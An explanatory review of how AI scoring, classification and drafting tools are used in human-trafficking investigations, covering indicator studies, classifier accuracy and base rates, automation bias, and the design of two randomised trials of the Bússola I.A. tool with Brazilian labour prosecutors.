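# How AI tools affect decisions in human-trafficking investigations: what has been studied

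## What trafficking investigators decide and where AI enters

Police, prosecutors and labour inspectors in several countries use artificial intelligence (AI) to search online advertisements, rank tips, match images and draft documents in human-trafficking cases. Very few studies have directly measured whether these tools change investigators' decisions or improve them. The only two known randomised trials, both with labour prosecutors in Brazil, have no reported results.

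### The crime, and why it is hard to find

Many countries take their legal definition of trafficking from the United Nations' *Protocol To Prevent Suppress And Punish Trafficking In Persons* (2000), also called the Palermo Protocol. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) oversees the protocol, and its *What is human trafficking* divides the definition into an act, a means and a purpose. The act is recruiting, transporting, transferring, harbouring or receiving a person. The means is how the trafficker gains or keeps control: force or threats, abduction, fraud, deception, abuse of power or of someone's vulnerability, or a payment to whoever already controls the victim. The purpose is exploitation, for instance in prostitution or forced labour. All three must be present if the victim is an adult, but the UN's migration agency, IOM, explains that the act and the purpose are enough if the victim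 is a child.

Trafficking does not require crossing a border. Of the victims authorities detected in 2024, 58% were trafficked domestically, according to UN News' *Digital tools fuel a new era of human trafficking, UN report reveals* (2026), which covers UNODC's latest global figures. Sexual exploitation made up 40% of detected trafficking and forced labour 38%, followed by forced criminal activity.

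Parts of the definition remain in dispute. UNODC names the role of a victim's consent, the meaning of "purpose of exploitation" and the scope of "abuse of a position of vulnerability". Somebody has to label past cases as trafficking or not before a model can learn from them, and because of these disputes, two competent lawyers may label the same case differently. Some elements of the crime are also harder to find in data than others. An advertisement, a plane ticket or a report of a crowded dormitory may point to an act, but the threat or lie that makes the act a crime usually passes between two people and isn't recorded in any database.

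Trafficking victims often do not report what happened to them. Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, interviewed 14 people who work on anti-trafficking AI, including developers, researchers and law enforcement officers. One interviewee who had taken part in data-driven investigations said that some victims "don't come forward" and others are "deported before they're even investigated". Nair, Lefebvre and colleagues (2025), in *Ask before you Build*, point to survivors who do not want to press charges or be rescued, and to others who fear the criminal justice system more than their traffickers.

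The victims in the records are therefore an unrepresentative sample. NE Herald's *Crises hindering victim identification* reports that UNODC's analysis of court cases found 41% of victims had escaped and reported their cases themselves. A tool that learns from such cases learns disproportionately about people who could escape. The number of detected victims is also a poor guide to how much trafficking there is. UN News' *Crises hindering victim identification* (2023) reported that the number fell by 11% in 2020, while the pandemic was making people more vulnerable to traffickers.

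Lawful situations can also look much like trafficking from the outside. An indicator is a feature of an advertisement, tip or situation that investigators take as a sign of trafficking. Do-Ngoc and Carmel note that features of escort advertisements commonly used as indicators also occur in consensual sex work, and that proposed indicators of labour trafficking appear in ordinary job advertisements for migrants. This overlap means that someone has to judge almost every case, though how much it weakens the indicators is an empirical question.

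### One case, from tip to review

An invented case illustrates where those judgements arise. A caller tells a labour hotline that a dozen men on a remote farm sleep in a shed, have not been paid for three months and are afraid to leave.

Some cases begin with a call, which joins a queue of other reports. Brazil alone received a record 4,515 reports of slave labour in 2025, 14% more than the year before, according to Prensa Latina's *Reports of slave labor set a new record in Brazil* (2026). Other cases begin when an agency uses search tools to look for trafficking. The Council of Europe's *Human trafficking in the UK* describes British authorities doing this with web crawlers, programs that visit and copy web pages automatically. Memex, a search platform that grew out of an American defence research programme, indexes over 100 million escort advertisements and is used by more than 200 law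 enforcement agencies, according to *Improving Reliability of Human Trafficking Alerts in Airports* (2025). Researchers have also written algorithms that search satellite data for illegal charcoal sites in the Brazilian Amazon, where the kilns stand in rows and give off thick smoke, according to Stanford University's *Satellite data reveals hidden labor trafficking in Brazil* (2026).

The next decision is triage, which means choosing which reports to examine first and which not to examine at all. Triage tools typically produce a risk score, a number that estimates how likely a case is to have some feature or outcome. Investigators have had such scores for escort advertisements for some years. The tool in the Brazilian trials, Bússola I.A., scores tips. *Decision Support for Human Trafficking Case Prioritization in Brazil* (Babiarz, 2024) describes how it works. A language model (software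 that reads and writes text) first turns the caller's narrative into a structured record of whether the tip mentions violence or children, whether it gives an address, and which economic sector it concerns. A second model then uses that record to estimate the likelihood that investigators will discover trafficking. This differs slightly from the likelihood that trafficking is occurring, because inspectors have discovered it only in places they visited.

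Mistakes are also hardest to notice in triage. A wasted trip leaves a record, but if the farm gets a low score and nobody goes, no one learns whether the men were there.

If the farm scores high, an investigator researches it from a desk, the stage with the widest choice of tools. Bússola I.A. writes a short summary of the tip, with the main reasons for its score, and maps all open tips so that the investigator can see whether neighbours have complained about the same owner. In other kinds of cases, investigators need to link scattered traces to one person or group. *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026) evaluates a tool at Britain's National Crime Agency that proposes links between offences and shows analysts its predictions beside other evidence about the offender's behaviour. *Connecting online criminal behavior with machine learning* (2026) studies ways to link possible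 traffickers online by writing style.

Image tools are meant to identify who is in a picture or where it was taken. Messaging services and social media typically remove the location data that a camera attaches to a file, so software has to infer the place from what the picture shows. *Computer Vision for Multimedia Geolocation in Human Trafficking Investigation* (Bamigbade, Scanlon and Sheppard, 2024) reviews 123 articles on this and related problems. One system in the review looks for a school uniform in a photograph of a child and identifies its colours and garments, which can indicate which school it belongs to.

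A link or a match is a lead, and someone has to decide whether to act on it. For the farm, acting means sending a task force of prosecutors and labour inspectors, who might also visit other farms on the same trip, as the map is meant to encourage. Some programmes also use AI in the field. Love Justice International, a charity, posts staff at transit points to interview travellers and assess their risk with machine-learning models. The staff then guide people at high risk to safety or refer them to the police. *Improving Reliability of Human Trafficking Alerts in Airports* credits this work with over 30,000 interceptions and more than 1,100 arrests. Those numbers don't measure how often the decisions to act were right, because an interception comes before the exploitation it is supposed to prevent.

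At the farm the team finds the dozen men and a foreman who has been holding their identity papers. The foreman also owes the owner money and has not been paid, so it is unclear whether he is a victim or an offender. Such questions are becoming more common, as the title of the Council of Europe's *Rising human trafficking for forced criminality* (2026) indicates. Many of the people whom traffickers force into crime work in online scam compounds. In Brazil, prosecutors and inspectors decide on the spot whether a worker should leave the site and enter the social programmes for trafficking victims. They may have read the tool's score and summary before they arrived.

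Few tools address this decision directly, though some systems grade how vulnerable a person is. Do-Ngoc and Carmel interviewed someone who builds tools for police and border settings, who objected that if a scheme gives priority only to women and children, "men can never have high vulnerability". UNODC found that the number of adult men among detected victims rose by 62% between 2019 and 2024, so such a scheme would misjudge a growing group.

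A prosecutor then has to choose between a settlement with the farm's owner, a civil lawsuit and criminal charges, which are rare in Brazil. The version of Bússola I.A. that Babiarz, Miller and Seiler (2026) are testing in *AI-Integrated Tools for Improved Civil Prosecution Outcomes in Trafficking Cases* uses language models to describe the inspection photographs, summarise interviews with workers and write first drafts of settlement petitions, lawsuits and appeals. It also attaches the relevant legal codes. The aim is to clear a backlog. The Stanford Human Trafficking Data Lab's *AI enhanced labor trafficking prosecution and civil penalties* cites preliminary evidence that AI tools reduce delays, but notes that no one has yet established whether they lead to more prosecutions.

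Finally, a supervisor, a court or a regulator may review what happened. This step has the least dedicated software. Reviewers can reconstruct what the tool displayed and what the investigator did with it only if the agency kept records of both. Outside bodies have begun to take an interest. The Council of Europe's *AI and human trafficking* (2026) announced a policy brief from its expert group on trafficking and a task force of the Baltic Sea states that calls for ethical and responsible use of AI.

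### What a tool can change

All of these products are decision-support tools. They rank, flag, link or summarise information, and a person decides. They can change which cases anyone sees, what the investigator believes about a case, what the investigator does, how much checking gets done, and who feels responsible for the result. A tool can change one of these without changing the others, so a study that measures only one can easily miss effects on the rest.

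The charcoal project mainly affects which cases come to the authorities' attention. According to Stanford University, the satellite tool led to nearly 200 sites that the authorities had not known about. Prosecutors inspected 130 of them and carried out ten times as many raids as in the past, and the number of rescued workers rose more than tenfold compared with typical years. Raids and rescues grew by roughly the same factor, so most of the gain seems to have come from visiting more sites, with perhaps some improvement in what each visit found. These are the developers' own before-and-after figures, and they cannot separate the effect of the tool from that of the extra raiding effort. The results could have occurred without any change in how prosecutors judged a site on arrival.

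Investigators also don't always act on what they believe. An investigator may accept that the farm is a likely trafficking site and still do nothing, because the only available team is 600 kilometres away. Whether investigators check the source is harder to observe than what they believe or do. An investigator who reads the summary and skips the caller's original words may make the same decision as before on most days, and the difference appears only when the summary has left out something important.

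In interviews with Do-Ngoc and Carmel, people assigned responsibility to whoever would handle the tool or its output next. A technology developer said that questioning the ethics of a use is "always on the applicator of that technology", meaning the user. An interviewee who works with dark-web intelligence described several layers of validation and then said that "this is up to the courts to decide". If users assume that the developer has tested the tool, nobody may think the checking is their job. This last point is supposition, and the researchers relied on interviews and did not observe anyone at work.

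Automation bias, a term from research on people and machines, means following a machine's output even when other available evidence shows that it is wrong. An investigator shows this bias by sending a team to a farm because of a high score, although the file contains last week's clean inspection report, or by dropping a tip because of a low score, although the caller described a locked gate and an armed guard. If the investigator has only the score to go on and it is wrong, the mistake comes from bad information rather than automation bias and needs a different remedy.

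Selective adherence means following a machine's advice mainly when it fits what one already believes. For example, an officer who expects trafficking victims to be young foreign women might act on high scores for advertisements that fit this expectation and find reasons to doubt high scores for building sites. Her overall rate of following the tool might seem reasonable, but its scores would make judgements she would have made anyway look objective. Urging officers to trust their own judgement may reduce automation bias but make selective adherence more likely. To tell which is happening, a researcher needs cases where the right answer is known and some idea of what each officer expected beforehand.

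### Agreement and influence

Agencies can easily count how often their officers' decisions match a tool's recommendations, but this count is a poor measure of the tool's influence. Suppose officers match the tool's score in 95 of 100 cases, but would have matched it in 88 if they had worked from the same files without seeing it, because most of the cases were clear. Although 95 matches look like near-total deference, the score's influence would be about 7 cases in 100.

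With the score, 5 decisions differ from it instead of 12, a net change of 7. Officers may have changed only 7 decisions, all to match the score. Or they may have changed as many as 12 to match it and 5 to differ from it, for example because some officers dislike being told what to do. The total number of changed decisions is therefore between 7 and 17.

The 95% agreement rate also doesn't show whether the changes were improvements. In the simplest case, 7 decisions moved towards the score. With the same 95% agreement, officers made three more correct decisions overall than they would have made alone if the score was right in 5 of those 7, but three fewer if it was right in only 2.

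The 88 is hard to establish in practice because once a tool is in daily use, every officer has seen the score, and there is no record of what they would have decided without it. A researcher can ask officers to write down a decision before the score appears, although this may make them more careful. A researcher can also give the tool to a randomly chosen group and compare their decisions with those of people who don't have it. Because colleagues talk and share screens, it can be better to randomly assign whole offices or regions. This design is called a cluster-randomised trial and is the one in use in Brazil. The starting point of the comparison also matters. If the tool decided which 100 cases reached the officers, a comparison that starts with those cases misses the tool's effect on the cases that never reached them.

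## Tests of whether the tools' signals indicate trafficking

A score that changes an officer's decision improves it only if the score is right. Researchers can measure how often a tool is right by comparing its output with whether each advertisement involved trafficking, but for most advertisements nobody knows. Most studies therefore compare the output with a substitute, usually an expert's opinion of the advertisement or a link between phone numbers.

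### How a classifier learns from labels

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories, such as "suspicious" and "not suspicious". To build one for escort advertisements, developers collect and label thousands of advertisements, turn the words and pictures into numbers, and adjust the classifier until its output matches the labels as closely as possible. Then they test it on labelled advertisements that it has not seen. Recall is the share of advertisements labelled suspicious that the classifier flags. Precision is the share of flagged advertisements that are labelled suspicious. If the labels recorded actual trafficking, precision would equal the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged cases that turn out to be trafficking.

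The labels usually record opinions. *Combating Human Trafficking with Deep Multimodal Models* (Tong, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known example, Trafficking-10K, a dataset built from a random sample of American and Canadian escort advertisements. Three people with experience in detecting trafficking read the advertisements and answered the question "In your opinion, would you consider this advertisement suspicious of human trafficking?" with one of seven options, from "Certainly no" to "Certainly yes". The researchers designed the interface to encourage intuitive answers. The dataset contains 3,257 suspected advertisements and 6,992 others, but the labels don't show whether anyone in the advertisements was a victim.

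The annotators agreed with each other 83% of the time on a shared set of 1,000 advertisements. Two police officers also labelled some of them, and their agreement with the annotators averaged only 62%. Tong and colleagues attribute the gap to the officers' knowing only local advertisements. Even if that explanation is right, the "correct" label depends partly on who reads the advertisement.

Tong and colleagues' model used both text and images. It had learned word meanings from a million other advertisements, so it could treat "cash" and "@a$h" as near-synonyms. Its precision was 71% and its recall was 62%. Tong and colleagues also reported human performance, at 77% and 71%, as an upper limit for the task. Both sets of figures measure how well the model or people predicted the annotators' opinions, so a model could match the annotators perfectly and still repeat all their mistakes about trafficking.

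In *A Non-Parametric Learning Approach to Identify Online Human Trafficking*, Alvari, Shakarian and Snyder (2016) used opinion labels because they lacked confirmed cases. They asked a trafficking survivor and a law enforcement analyst to label advertisements by hand.

Some developers avoid the problem by giving the model a different task. *Connecting online criminal behavior with machine learning* includes a dataset of 27,619 text descriptions and 55,115 images from Backpage, an American classified-advertising site that the authorities closed in 2018. The model has to identify which vendor posted an advertisement. This is easier to check than whether the advertisement involves trafficking, but a correct answer shows only that two advertisements have the same source.

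### Indicators compared with known cases

Lugo-Graulich (2022), in *Indicators of Sex Trafficking in Online Escort Ads*, started from closed investigations instead. The research team collected 1,586 advertisements from 318 cases in seven American states. For most cases, the team read the files and decided whether the facts met the federal definition of sex trafficking. For most of the massage cases, it relied on outcomes that another researcher had confirmed with prosecuting agencies. The team found that 79% of the advertisements came from trafficking cases and 9% from cases that did not involve trafficking. The files on the other 12% had too little detail to tell.

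The team tested 27 possible indicators, and four of them predicted trafficking after it controlled for the others. The main results for advertisements outside the massage trade were:

| Feature of the advertisement | Association with trafficking |
|---|---|
| Disguised phone number, for example with digits spelled out | Almost 12 times the odds |
| Description of the provider's ethnicity | Over 5 times the odds |
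| Assurances of trustworthiness, such as "100% independent" | Over 4 times the odds |
| Language suggesting youth | Over 4 times the odds |
| Stated age under 23 | Not significant |
| Prices, client screening or several providers | Not significant |
| Round-the-clock availability | 10% lower |
| Language suggesting movement, such as "new in town" | Over 70% lower |

The first four results are odds ratios from logistic regression, though Lugo-Graulich describes them as "times as likely". About nine in ten advertisements with a known outcome belonged to trafficking cases, so a twelvefold rise in probability is unlikely.

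Investigators relied on several of the features that failed the test. For example, they named a youthful look as one of their main reasons for examining an advertisement, but photographs of people who looked suspiciously young appeared three to four times as often in the non-trafficking and unknown groups as in trafficking advertisements.

The result for movement also shows how much findings depend on the way researchers group phrases. References to being new in town made up 25% of the movement language in trafficking advertisements and 11% in the others. References to touring several places made up 17% in trafficking advertisements and 40% in the others. A single "movement" indicator therefore combines a type of phrase associated with trafficking with one associated with the other advertisements.

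This is the best evidence available on escort advertisements, but the comparison group is only about 140 advertisements, or nine per cent of the sample. They come from cases that police had already chosen to investigate, so they may differ from the ordinary advertisements that a screening tool mostly processes. In *Unconventional Wisdom* (2024), the National Institute of Justice, the US agency that paid for the research, asks for replication with more data and cautions that advertisements alone cannot establish trafficking.

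### Indicators in ordinary advertisements

An indicator also needs to be uncommon where there is no trafficking. In *Identifying human trafficking indicators in the UK online sex market*, Giommoni and Ikwu (2021) checked 17,362 advertisements for female sex workers on Britain's largest dedicated platform against ten indicators. About 81% had at least one. Giommoni and Ikwu present the method as a quick first screen, to be followed by more accurate tools, but a screen that kept every advertisement with at least one indicator would remove only about a fifth of them. Requiring several indicators would remove more, but researchers would need case outcomes to tell whether the right advertisements remained.

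Labour-trafficking indicators are even worse at distinguishing trafficking from other work. Researchers examined 430 advertisements on a major Lithuanian website for people seeking work abroad and found at least one commonly used indicator in 98.4% of them. It is very unlikely that nearly all of these jobs involved trafficking.

### Newer classifiers and language models

In *The Trafficker's Pitch*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) sought to label job advertisements without relying on anyone's reading of the text. They gathered 85,841 advertisements, many from Chinese- and Russian-language boards that serve the United States, and labeled each one risky if its phone number also appeared on an escort website and safe otherwise. Police use such links to find leads, but a shared number doesn't show coercion, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that legitimate businesses may reuse their numbers.

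To check the label, human coders looked for known trafficking indicators in 420 advertisements and found at least one in 239 of the 250 labelled risky and 9 of the 170 labelled safe. Part of this difference follows from the definitions, so it supports the label less strongly than it appears to. An advertisement needed a phone number to count as risky, and one of the indicators was a request to make contact outside the platform. Many of the safe advertisements gave no phone number. The 5% rate among safe advertisements is also hard to reconcile with the 98.4% on the Lithuanian site, unless the markets differ greatly or these coders applied the indicators much more strictly.

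The researchers then trained several models and combined their predictions by vote. The paper's text gives this combined classifier a precision of 99% and a recall of 94%, but its results table gives 96% and 99%. By either set of figures, the classifier reproduces the phone-number label very well. It may do so partly by recognising massage jobs, which were by far the largest risky group, with 9,558 of 16,041 massage advertisements labelled risky.

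Zhou and colleagues also tested general-purpose language models, using instructions that drew on United Nations wording about trafficking. DeepSeek v3.2 matched the label 81% of the time without examples and 79% with a few. Google's Gemini scored 63% with and without examples. The smallest model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen, rose from 12% to 81% when given examples, while a larger version rose from 27% to 42%. An agency that relied on such a model would need to test the exact instructions it planned to use, since small changes to them can evidently affect the results a great deal.

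The trained classifiers did better overall, but the comparison was uneven. They learned from thousands of examples labeled by the phone-number rule, while the language models had instructions about trafficking and at most a handful of examples. If a language model classified an advertisement as harmless but its phone number also appeared on an escort site, the test counted an error, even if nobody was being exploited. Newer models might match the labels more closely, but that would not show whether the labels are correct.

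### What an advertisement leaves out

In *Good Tech, Bad Tech* (2022), Richard Kjellgren, a researcher at the University of Stirling, doubts that more sophisticated models can solve this problem. Kjellgren argues that escort advertisements are written to attract clients and may not describe the person's circumstances, or even the services on offer. The text is unlikely to show whether the person is in debt to a smuggler, fears deportation or can turn down a client, all of which matter a great deal to whether she is exploited.

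The features that do appear often have innocent explanations. Poor English is a common indicator, but in some places most sex workers are migrants. According to *Combatting Human Trafficking in the Cyberspace* (2023), researchers also treat signs of organisation as a risk indicator because trafficking is an organised activity. Kjellgren replies that some independent escorts pay agencies to do their marketing, and that others work together for safety or company. He also objects to the yes-or-no label because exploitation ranges from an unfair manager to physical control, and a model trained on two categories can't show the degrees in between.

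Kjellgren is right that advertisements lack the facts an investigator most needs. He goes further in *An Automated Methodology for Digital Investigations of Exploitation in the Sex Market* (2023), writing that no available evidence suggests indicators can reliably separate voluntary sex work from exploitation. Lugo-Graulich's results count somewhat against this, since four features were informative in that sample. But a feature that is informative across hundreds of advertisements can still be a poor basis for judging a single one.

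Kjellgren's alternative is to start from a case that police already have reason to investigate. An officer enters a phone number, and the software finds every advertisement connected to it through shared numbers or user accounts. In a collection of 213,693 British advertisements, one such network contained 3,180 advertisements, 399 phone numbers and 164 accounts. The software does not estimate whether the network is exploitative. Kjellgren relies on offline evidence for that, and he has the same reservations about screening by hand with a checklist such as STIM, a British police indicator matrix.

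Tool builders have mostly responded to such concerns by claiming less for their flags, though not in direct reply to Kjellgren. *FlagIt* (2017), which describes a system that tags features of sex advertisements, calls flagging trafficking directly without a field investigation "extremely problematic in practice." Zhou and colleagues likewise ask users to treat their classifier's output as a sign of potential risk. Tong and colleagues stress that police need such tools because advertisers post tens of thousands of sex advertisements a day in the United States and Canada, too many for officers to read.

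Do-Ngoc and Carmel found in interviews that some builders worry more about missing victims than about false alarms. One builder who works with dark-web intelligence summarized the safeguards as "label it, audit it, validate it", with spot checks for bias and audits of where data came from. These checks can catch unreliable output, but they don't establish whether the categories make sense. Another team built a screening tool that asks workers whether they want help to leave, which is closer to Kjellgren's position.

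If a flag is only a lead, its value depends on how many false leads come with each true one.

### What a flag is worth when trafficking is rare

Suppose a tool screens 10,000 advertisements, 2% of which involve trafficking. It flags 80% of the trafficking advertisements and 5% of the rest. These figures are hypothetical.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trafficking | 160 | 40 | 200 |
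| Not trafficking | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

Only 160 of the 650 flags are true, so the positive predictive value is about 25%. The other flags point to people who are not trafficking victims. They outnumber the true flags, even though the tool wrongly flags just one in twenty harmless advertisements, because harmless advertisements are far more common. The tool is still useful, because 650 advertisements picked at random would include only about 13 trafficking cases. Overall accuracy is misleading here. The tool classifies 94.7% of the advertisements correctly, but a tool that never flagged anything would classify 98% correctly.

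The result depends heavily on the base rate, the share of advertisements that really involve trafficking. At a base rate of 0.5%, the same tool's positive predictive value falls to about 7%. At 32%, roughly the share of advertisements in Trafficking-10K that are suspected of involving trafficking, it rises to 88%. *FlagIt* acknowledges that the true rate for escort advertisements is unknown, so a vendor who quotes a positive predictive value should also give the share of trafficking cases in the test data.

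The same arithmetic applies to the job-advertisement classifier. Zhou and colleagues trained their models on samples in which 20% or 50% of advertisements were risky, compared with 3.3% in the full collection. If half of the test advertisements were risky, a model with 99% precision and 94% recall would have a precision of about 77% at the original 3.3%. The other reported result, 96% precision and 99% recall, would fall to a precision of about 45%. All these percentages are based on matching phone numbers, not confirmed trafficking.

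Lugo-Graulich's strongest indicator, a disguised phone number, also looks weaker where trafficking is rare. If 2% of advertisements with an ordinary phone number involved trafficking, odds twelve times as high would mean that about 20% of those with a disguised number did. That would justify a closer look, but most of the advertisements with disguised numbers would not involve trafficking.

Police have had similar results searching by hand. Stings that began with searches of escort advertisements typically found few victims for the number of advertisements examined, according to the National Institute of Justice, and some agencies have stopped running them.

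False flags also affect the people police visit. Kjellgren notes that even a welfare check can frighten sex workers and disrupt their business. He adds that these checks can damage sex workers' relations with the police, who then lose a source of information about real exploitation. A positive predictive value of 25% may be acceptable if each false flag takes two minutes of an analyst's time, but it is much harder to defend if each one sends officers to somebody's door.

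### How flags shape the next training data

Suppose police investigate all 650 flagged advertisements, reach the right conclusion every time and send the results to the developer. These labels are much better than opinions, but they omit the 40 trafficking advertisements the tool missed. If the developer assumes that all unflagged advertisements were harmless, the next model will be trained to ignore those 40. The tool's recall will also appear to be 100%, because it flagged all 160 known cases, although its real recall was 80%.

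The gap can also distort what trafficking looks like in the data. Suppose 150 of the 200 trafficking advertisements use youthful language, and the tool catches 140 of these but only 20 of the other 50. Youthful language then appears in 75% of all the trafficking advertisements but in 87.5% of the confirmed cases. A model trained on those cases will probably give youthful language more weight and miss more victims whose advertisements lack it. Police would then investigate fewer of those advertisements, so even fewer would appear in the next round of data.

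Lugo-Graulich encountered a version of this problem without any retraining. Youthful language may have been common in the case files partly because investigators had long searched for it, and the report advises caution about that indicator. Selection can also have the opposite effect. Searches for young-looking photographs bring many harmless advertisements into police files, whereas cases that start with a victim's own account are likely to involve trafficking. Young-looking photographs could then seem to point away from trafficking even if they were unrelated to it across all advertisements. So the case files alone can't show how far either result would hold in the wider market.

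Bússola I.A. has a similar gap because it learns only from inspected sites. The direct remedy is to investigate some cases at random, whatever their score. In the hypothetical example, however, only about four of 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged advertisements would involve trafficking. Few agencies could spare the staff for these checks, which would also burden hundreds of people who had given no cause for suspicion.

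A cheaper test is to collect cases that were discovered another way, such as through a hotline call or a victim's own report, and check whether the tool would have flagged the related advertisements. This would reveal some of the cases the tool misses, but would leave out victims who never managed to call or escape.

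## Randomised trials with labour prosecutors in Brazil

A tool that scored every tip correctly might still not change investigators' results, because they might ignore it or already know which cases are worst. To find out whether a tool does change results, researchers have registered two cluster-randomised trials in Brazil of Bússola I.A. (*bússola* is Portuguese for "compass"). Stanford University's Human Trafficking Data Lab built the tool with Brazil's Federal Labor Prosecution Office. Neither trial had a published result by early December 2026, but the outlines of both designs are public.

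### How Bússola I.A. works

Bússola I.A. is a dashboard inside the case management system that prosecutors already use. The language model's structured record of each tip also has fields for debt bondage, sexual exploitation and the likely number of victims, according to the Stanford Human Trafficking Data Lab's *Better Targeted Anti-Trafficking Inspection Efforts in Brazil*.

The second model scores the tip from these fields rather than the caller's words, so it can't correct a mistake in the first step. If the caller in the farm case said that the foreman was "looking after" the men's identity papers, and the language model didn't recognise this as a sign of forced labour, the score will probably be too low.

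Babiarz describes the score as an estimate of both the likelihood that investigators will find trafficking and the priority of the tip. A tip that almost certainly involves two adults could rank above or below a much less certain tip involving thirty people, some of them children, depending on how the developers weighed likelihood against severity. The lab's project pages and trial registrations don't include this weighting or any figures for the score's accuracy.

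The tool's summary shows which fields raised the score, but not whether those fields are correct. To check that, a prosecutor has to read the original tip, which takes the time the summary is largely meant to save.

The software maps open tips, searches government databases for an employer's past labour, safety and environmental violations, and summarises the records it finds. Prosecutors typically did this search and summary themselves. According to Babiarz and colleagues, the later features, which draft documents and describe evidence, are meant to make filings faster and more complete.

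### Which offices have the tool

Both trials use the same 23 prosecutorial jurisdictions, which roughly correspond to Brazil's states. The researchers divided them by caseload over the previous ten years, so that the busiest offices could not all end up in one group. A computer then chose six of the 12 quieter jurisdictions and five of the 11 busier ones to receive the tool, leaving the other 12 as controls.

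In the second trial, the treated offices receive training and technical support as well as the software, according to *Evaluating the Impact of an AI Tool to Process Labor Trafficking Cases*, a page by Innovations for Poverty Action, the research charity that funds the trial. Any effect will therefore come from the combination, and an agency that installed the software without the training might not get the same result.

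| | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Scores, summaries and map | The same, plus evidence descriptions and draft filings |
| Listed period of use | October 2024 to September 2025 | October 2024 to March 2026 |
| Date of registration | August 2024 | June 2026 |
| Main outcome | Victims rescued per task force | Value of civil penalties per trafficking case |
| Planned sample | 460 task forces | At least 700 cases |
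| Results | None published | Due in 2027 |

### How large an effect the first trial could detect

Over the ten years before the trial, task forces of prosecutors and labour inspectors rescued an average of 6.9 people each. The standard deviation was 16.65, more than twice the mean, so many operations probably found few or no victims, while a small number found very large groups.

Task forces in the same jurisdiction also tend to resemble each other, because they share prosecutors and local industries. An extra task force from the same place therefore adds less information than one from somewhere new. The intracluster correlation measures this resemblance as the share of all variation that lies between jurisdictions. Babiarz estimated it at 0.027 from historical records. With 460 task forces, or 20 per jurisdiction, the usual correction is:

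Design effect = 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.027 ≈ 1.51

With a design effect of 1.51, the 460 task forces provide about as much information as 304 independent ones (460 / 1.51). This assumes that every jurisdiction runs the same number of task forces. If the standard deviation of that number were, hypothetically, 60% of the mean, the design effect would be about 1.71 and the 460 would be equivalent to about 269 independent task forces.

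Babiarz calculated that the trial could detect a rise from 6.9 to 11.9 rescues per task force, an increase of 72%. The figure of 304 gives a similar result, since it implies a standard error of about 1.9 rescues for the difference between the two groups. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 5.4 rescues.

Much smaller gains would still be worth having. If the tool raised rescues by 30%, from 6.9 to about 9, a trial of this size would find a significant effect less than one time in five. A null result would therefore be weak evidence that the tool does not work. A significant result would also need caution. The estimated gain would have to be at least 3.7 rescues to pass the usual threshold, so if the true gain were about 2, any significant estimate in the tool's favour would overstate it by 80% or more.

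One very large raid could also skew the comparison. The treated jurisdictions should have about 220 task forces, so a single operation that freed 220 people would raise their average by about one rescue per task force. The full analysis plan, which may deal with such outliers, is not public.

### What counts as a rescue

The average number of people rescued per task force can change even if the total does not. For example, an office might run 20 task forces a year and rescue 7 people on each, or 140 in total. If it used the map to combine neighbouring sites into 14 larger operations and rescued 10 people on each, the total would still be 140, but the average would rise by 43%. The office would benefit from making six fewer trips, but it would not rescue any more people. Conversely, if the tool freed up time for extra raids on smaller farms, total rescues could rise while the average fell.

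Babiarz lists three secondary outcomes that would help explain such changes: the share of task forces that find trafficking, the number of cases each task force investigates, and the number of people rescued when one succeeds. In the example, the number of cases investigated would show that the office was combining cases. Total rescues per jurisdiction would also be useful, but Babiarz does not list them.

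The count of rescued workers also depends on the judgement of people who use the tool, because a worker counts as rescued only if the prosecutors and inspectors on site decide to treat him as a victim. Prosecutors in the treated offices know they have the tool and may have seen its score.

Some of these decisions are hard. Stanford Health Policy's *Stanford Researchers Investigate Human Trafficking Alongside Brazilian Partners in the Amazon Rainforest* describes a charcoal worker who said he worked 16 to 18 hours a day but would not say whether he was there against his will. Mike Baiocchi, a lab member who joined the visit, said that even people the team considers trafficked "may have complicated feelings about being removed". Brazil's category of modern slavery is also broad. The country's "Dirty List", a public register of employers linked to modern slavery, covers arduous working days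 and degrading conditions as well as debt bondage and restricted movement, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Modern slavery contaminates global supply chains for Brazilian beef and leather* (2025).

Stanford Impact Labs' *How a Stanford Lab is Helping Brazil Detect and Prosecute Modern Slavery* reports that the lab surveyed agricultural households in four Brazilian states and found that nearly 95% of workers had experienced at least one exploitative practice related to trafficking. For most of these workers, the exploitation did not meet the definition of trafficking.

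A high score could make rescue more likely in a doubtful case. This might be an improvement if the summary drew the prosecutor's attention to something important, but the score might simply make the prosecutor expect to find victims. Rescues would rise either way. To help distinguish the two, reviewers who did not know which offices had the tool could classify a sample of workers from the photographs and interviews. Babiarz does not mention such a review in the public registration.

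### What the control offices had already seen

The trial's comparison is reliable only if the control offices work much as they would have without the tool. They may not, because the Stanford Human Trafficking Data Lab launched Bússola I.A. in October 2023, a year before the trial began. The lab reports "widespread adoption" since the launch and says prosecutors have changed their workflows. It does not say which offices adopted the tool or when, so some of this adoption may have happened in the treated offices during the trial.

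If control offices had an early version and lost it in October 2024, the trial partly measures the effect of taking a tool away. If they kept it, the trial measures only the benefit of a better version. Innovations for Poverty Action writes that control offices in the second trial use the standard system "without the complementary information", which suggests that they have no access now. But a prosecutor who had learned from the map to look for neighbouring complaints could still do so with an ordinary map.

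Habits like this would probably make the tool look less effective than it is. If the tool added five rescues per task force, but control offices had kept habits that added two, the measured difference would be only three, which the trial would probably miss. Login records from October 2023 to September 2024, broken down by jurisdiction, would show how serious the problem is.

Treated and control offices may also compete for the same task forces, which need inspectors and sometimes an armed police escort. If a persuasive summary helps a treated office get a team first, a control office may have to postpone its own raid. The difference between the groups would then exaggerate what the tool could achieve if every office had it.

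### What is known so far

The first trial's registry entry, last updated in September 2024, gives an end date of July 2026 and no results. The abstract of a talk by the lab's lead researcher, on WiDS Worldwide's page *Kimberly Babiarz*, nevertheless claims "immediate success" for early versions of the lab's tools, apparently including the satellite system as well as Bússola I.A. The abstract gives no numbers or comparison group. Innovations for Poverty Action writes only that early observations of the tool's use suggest promise.

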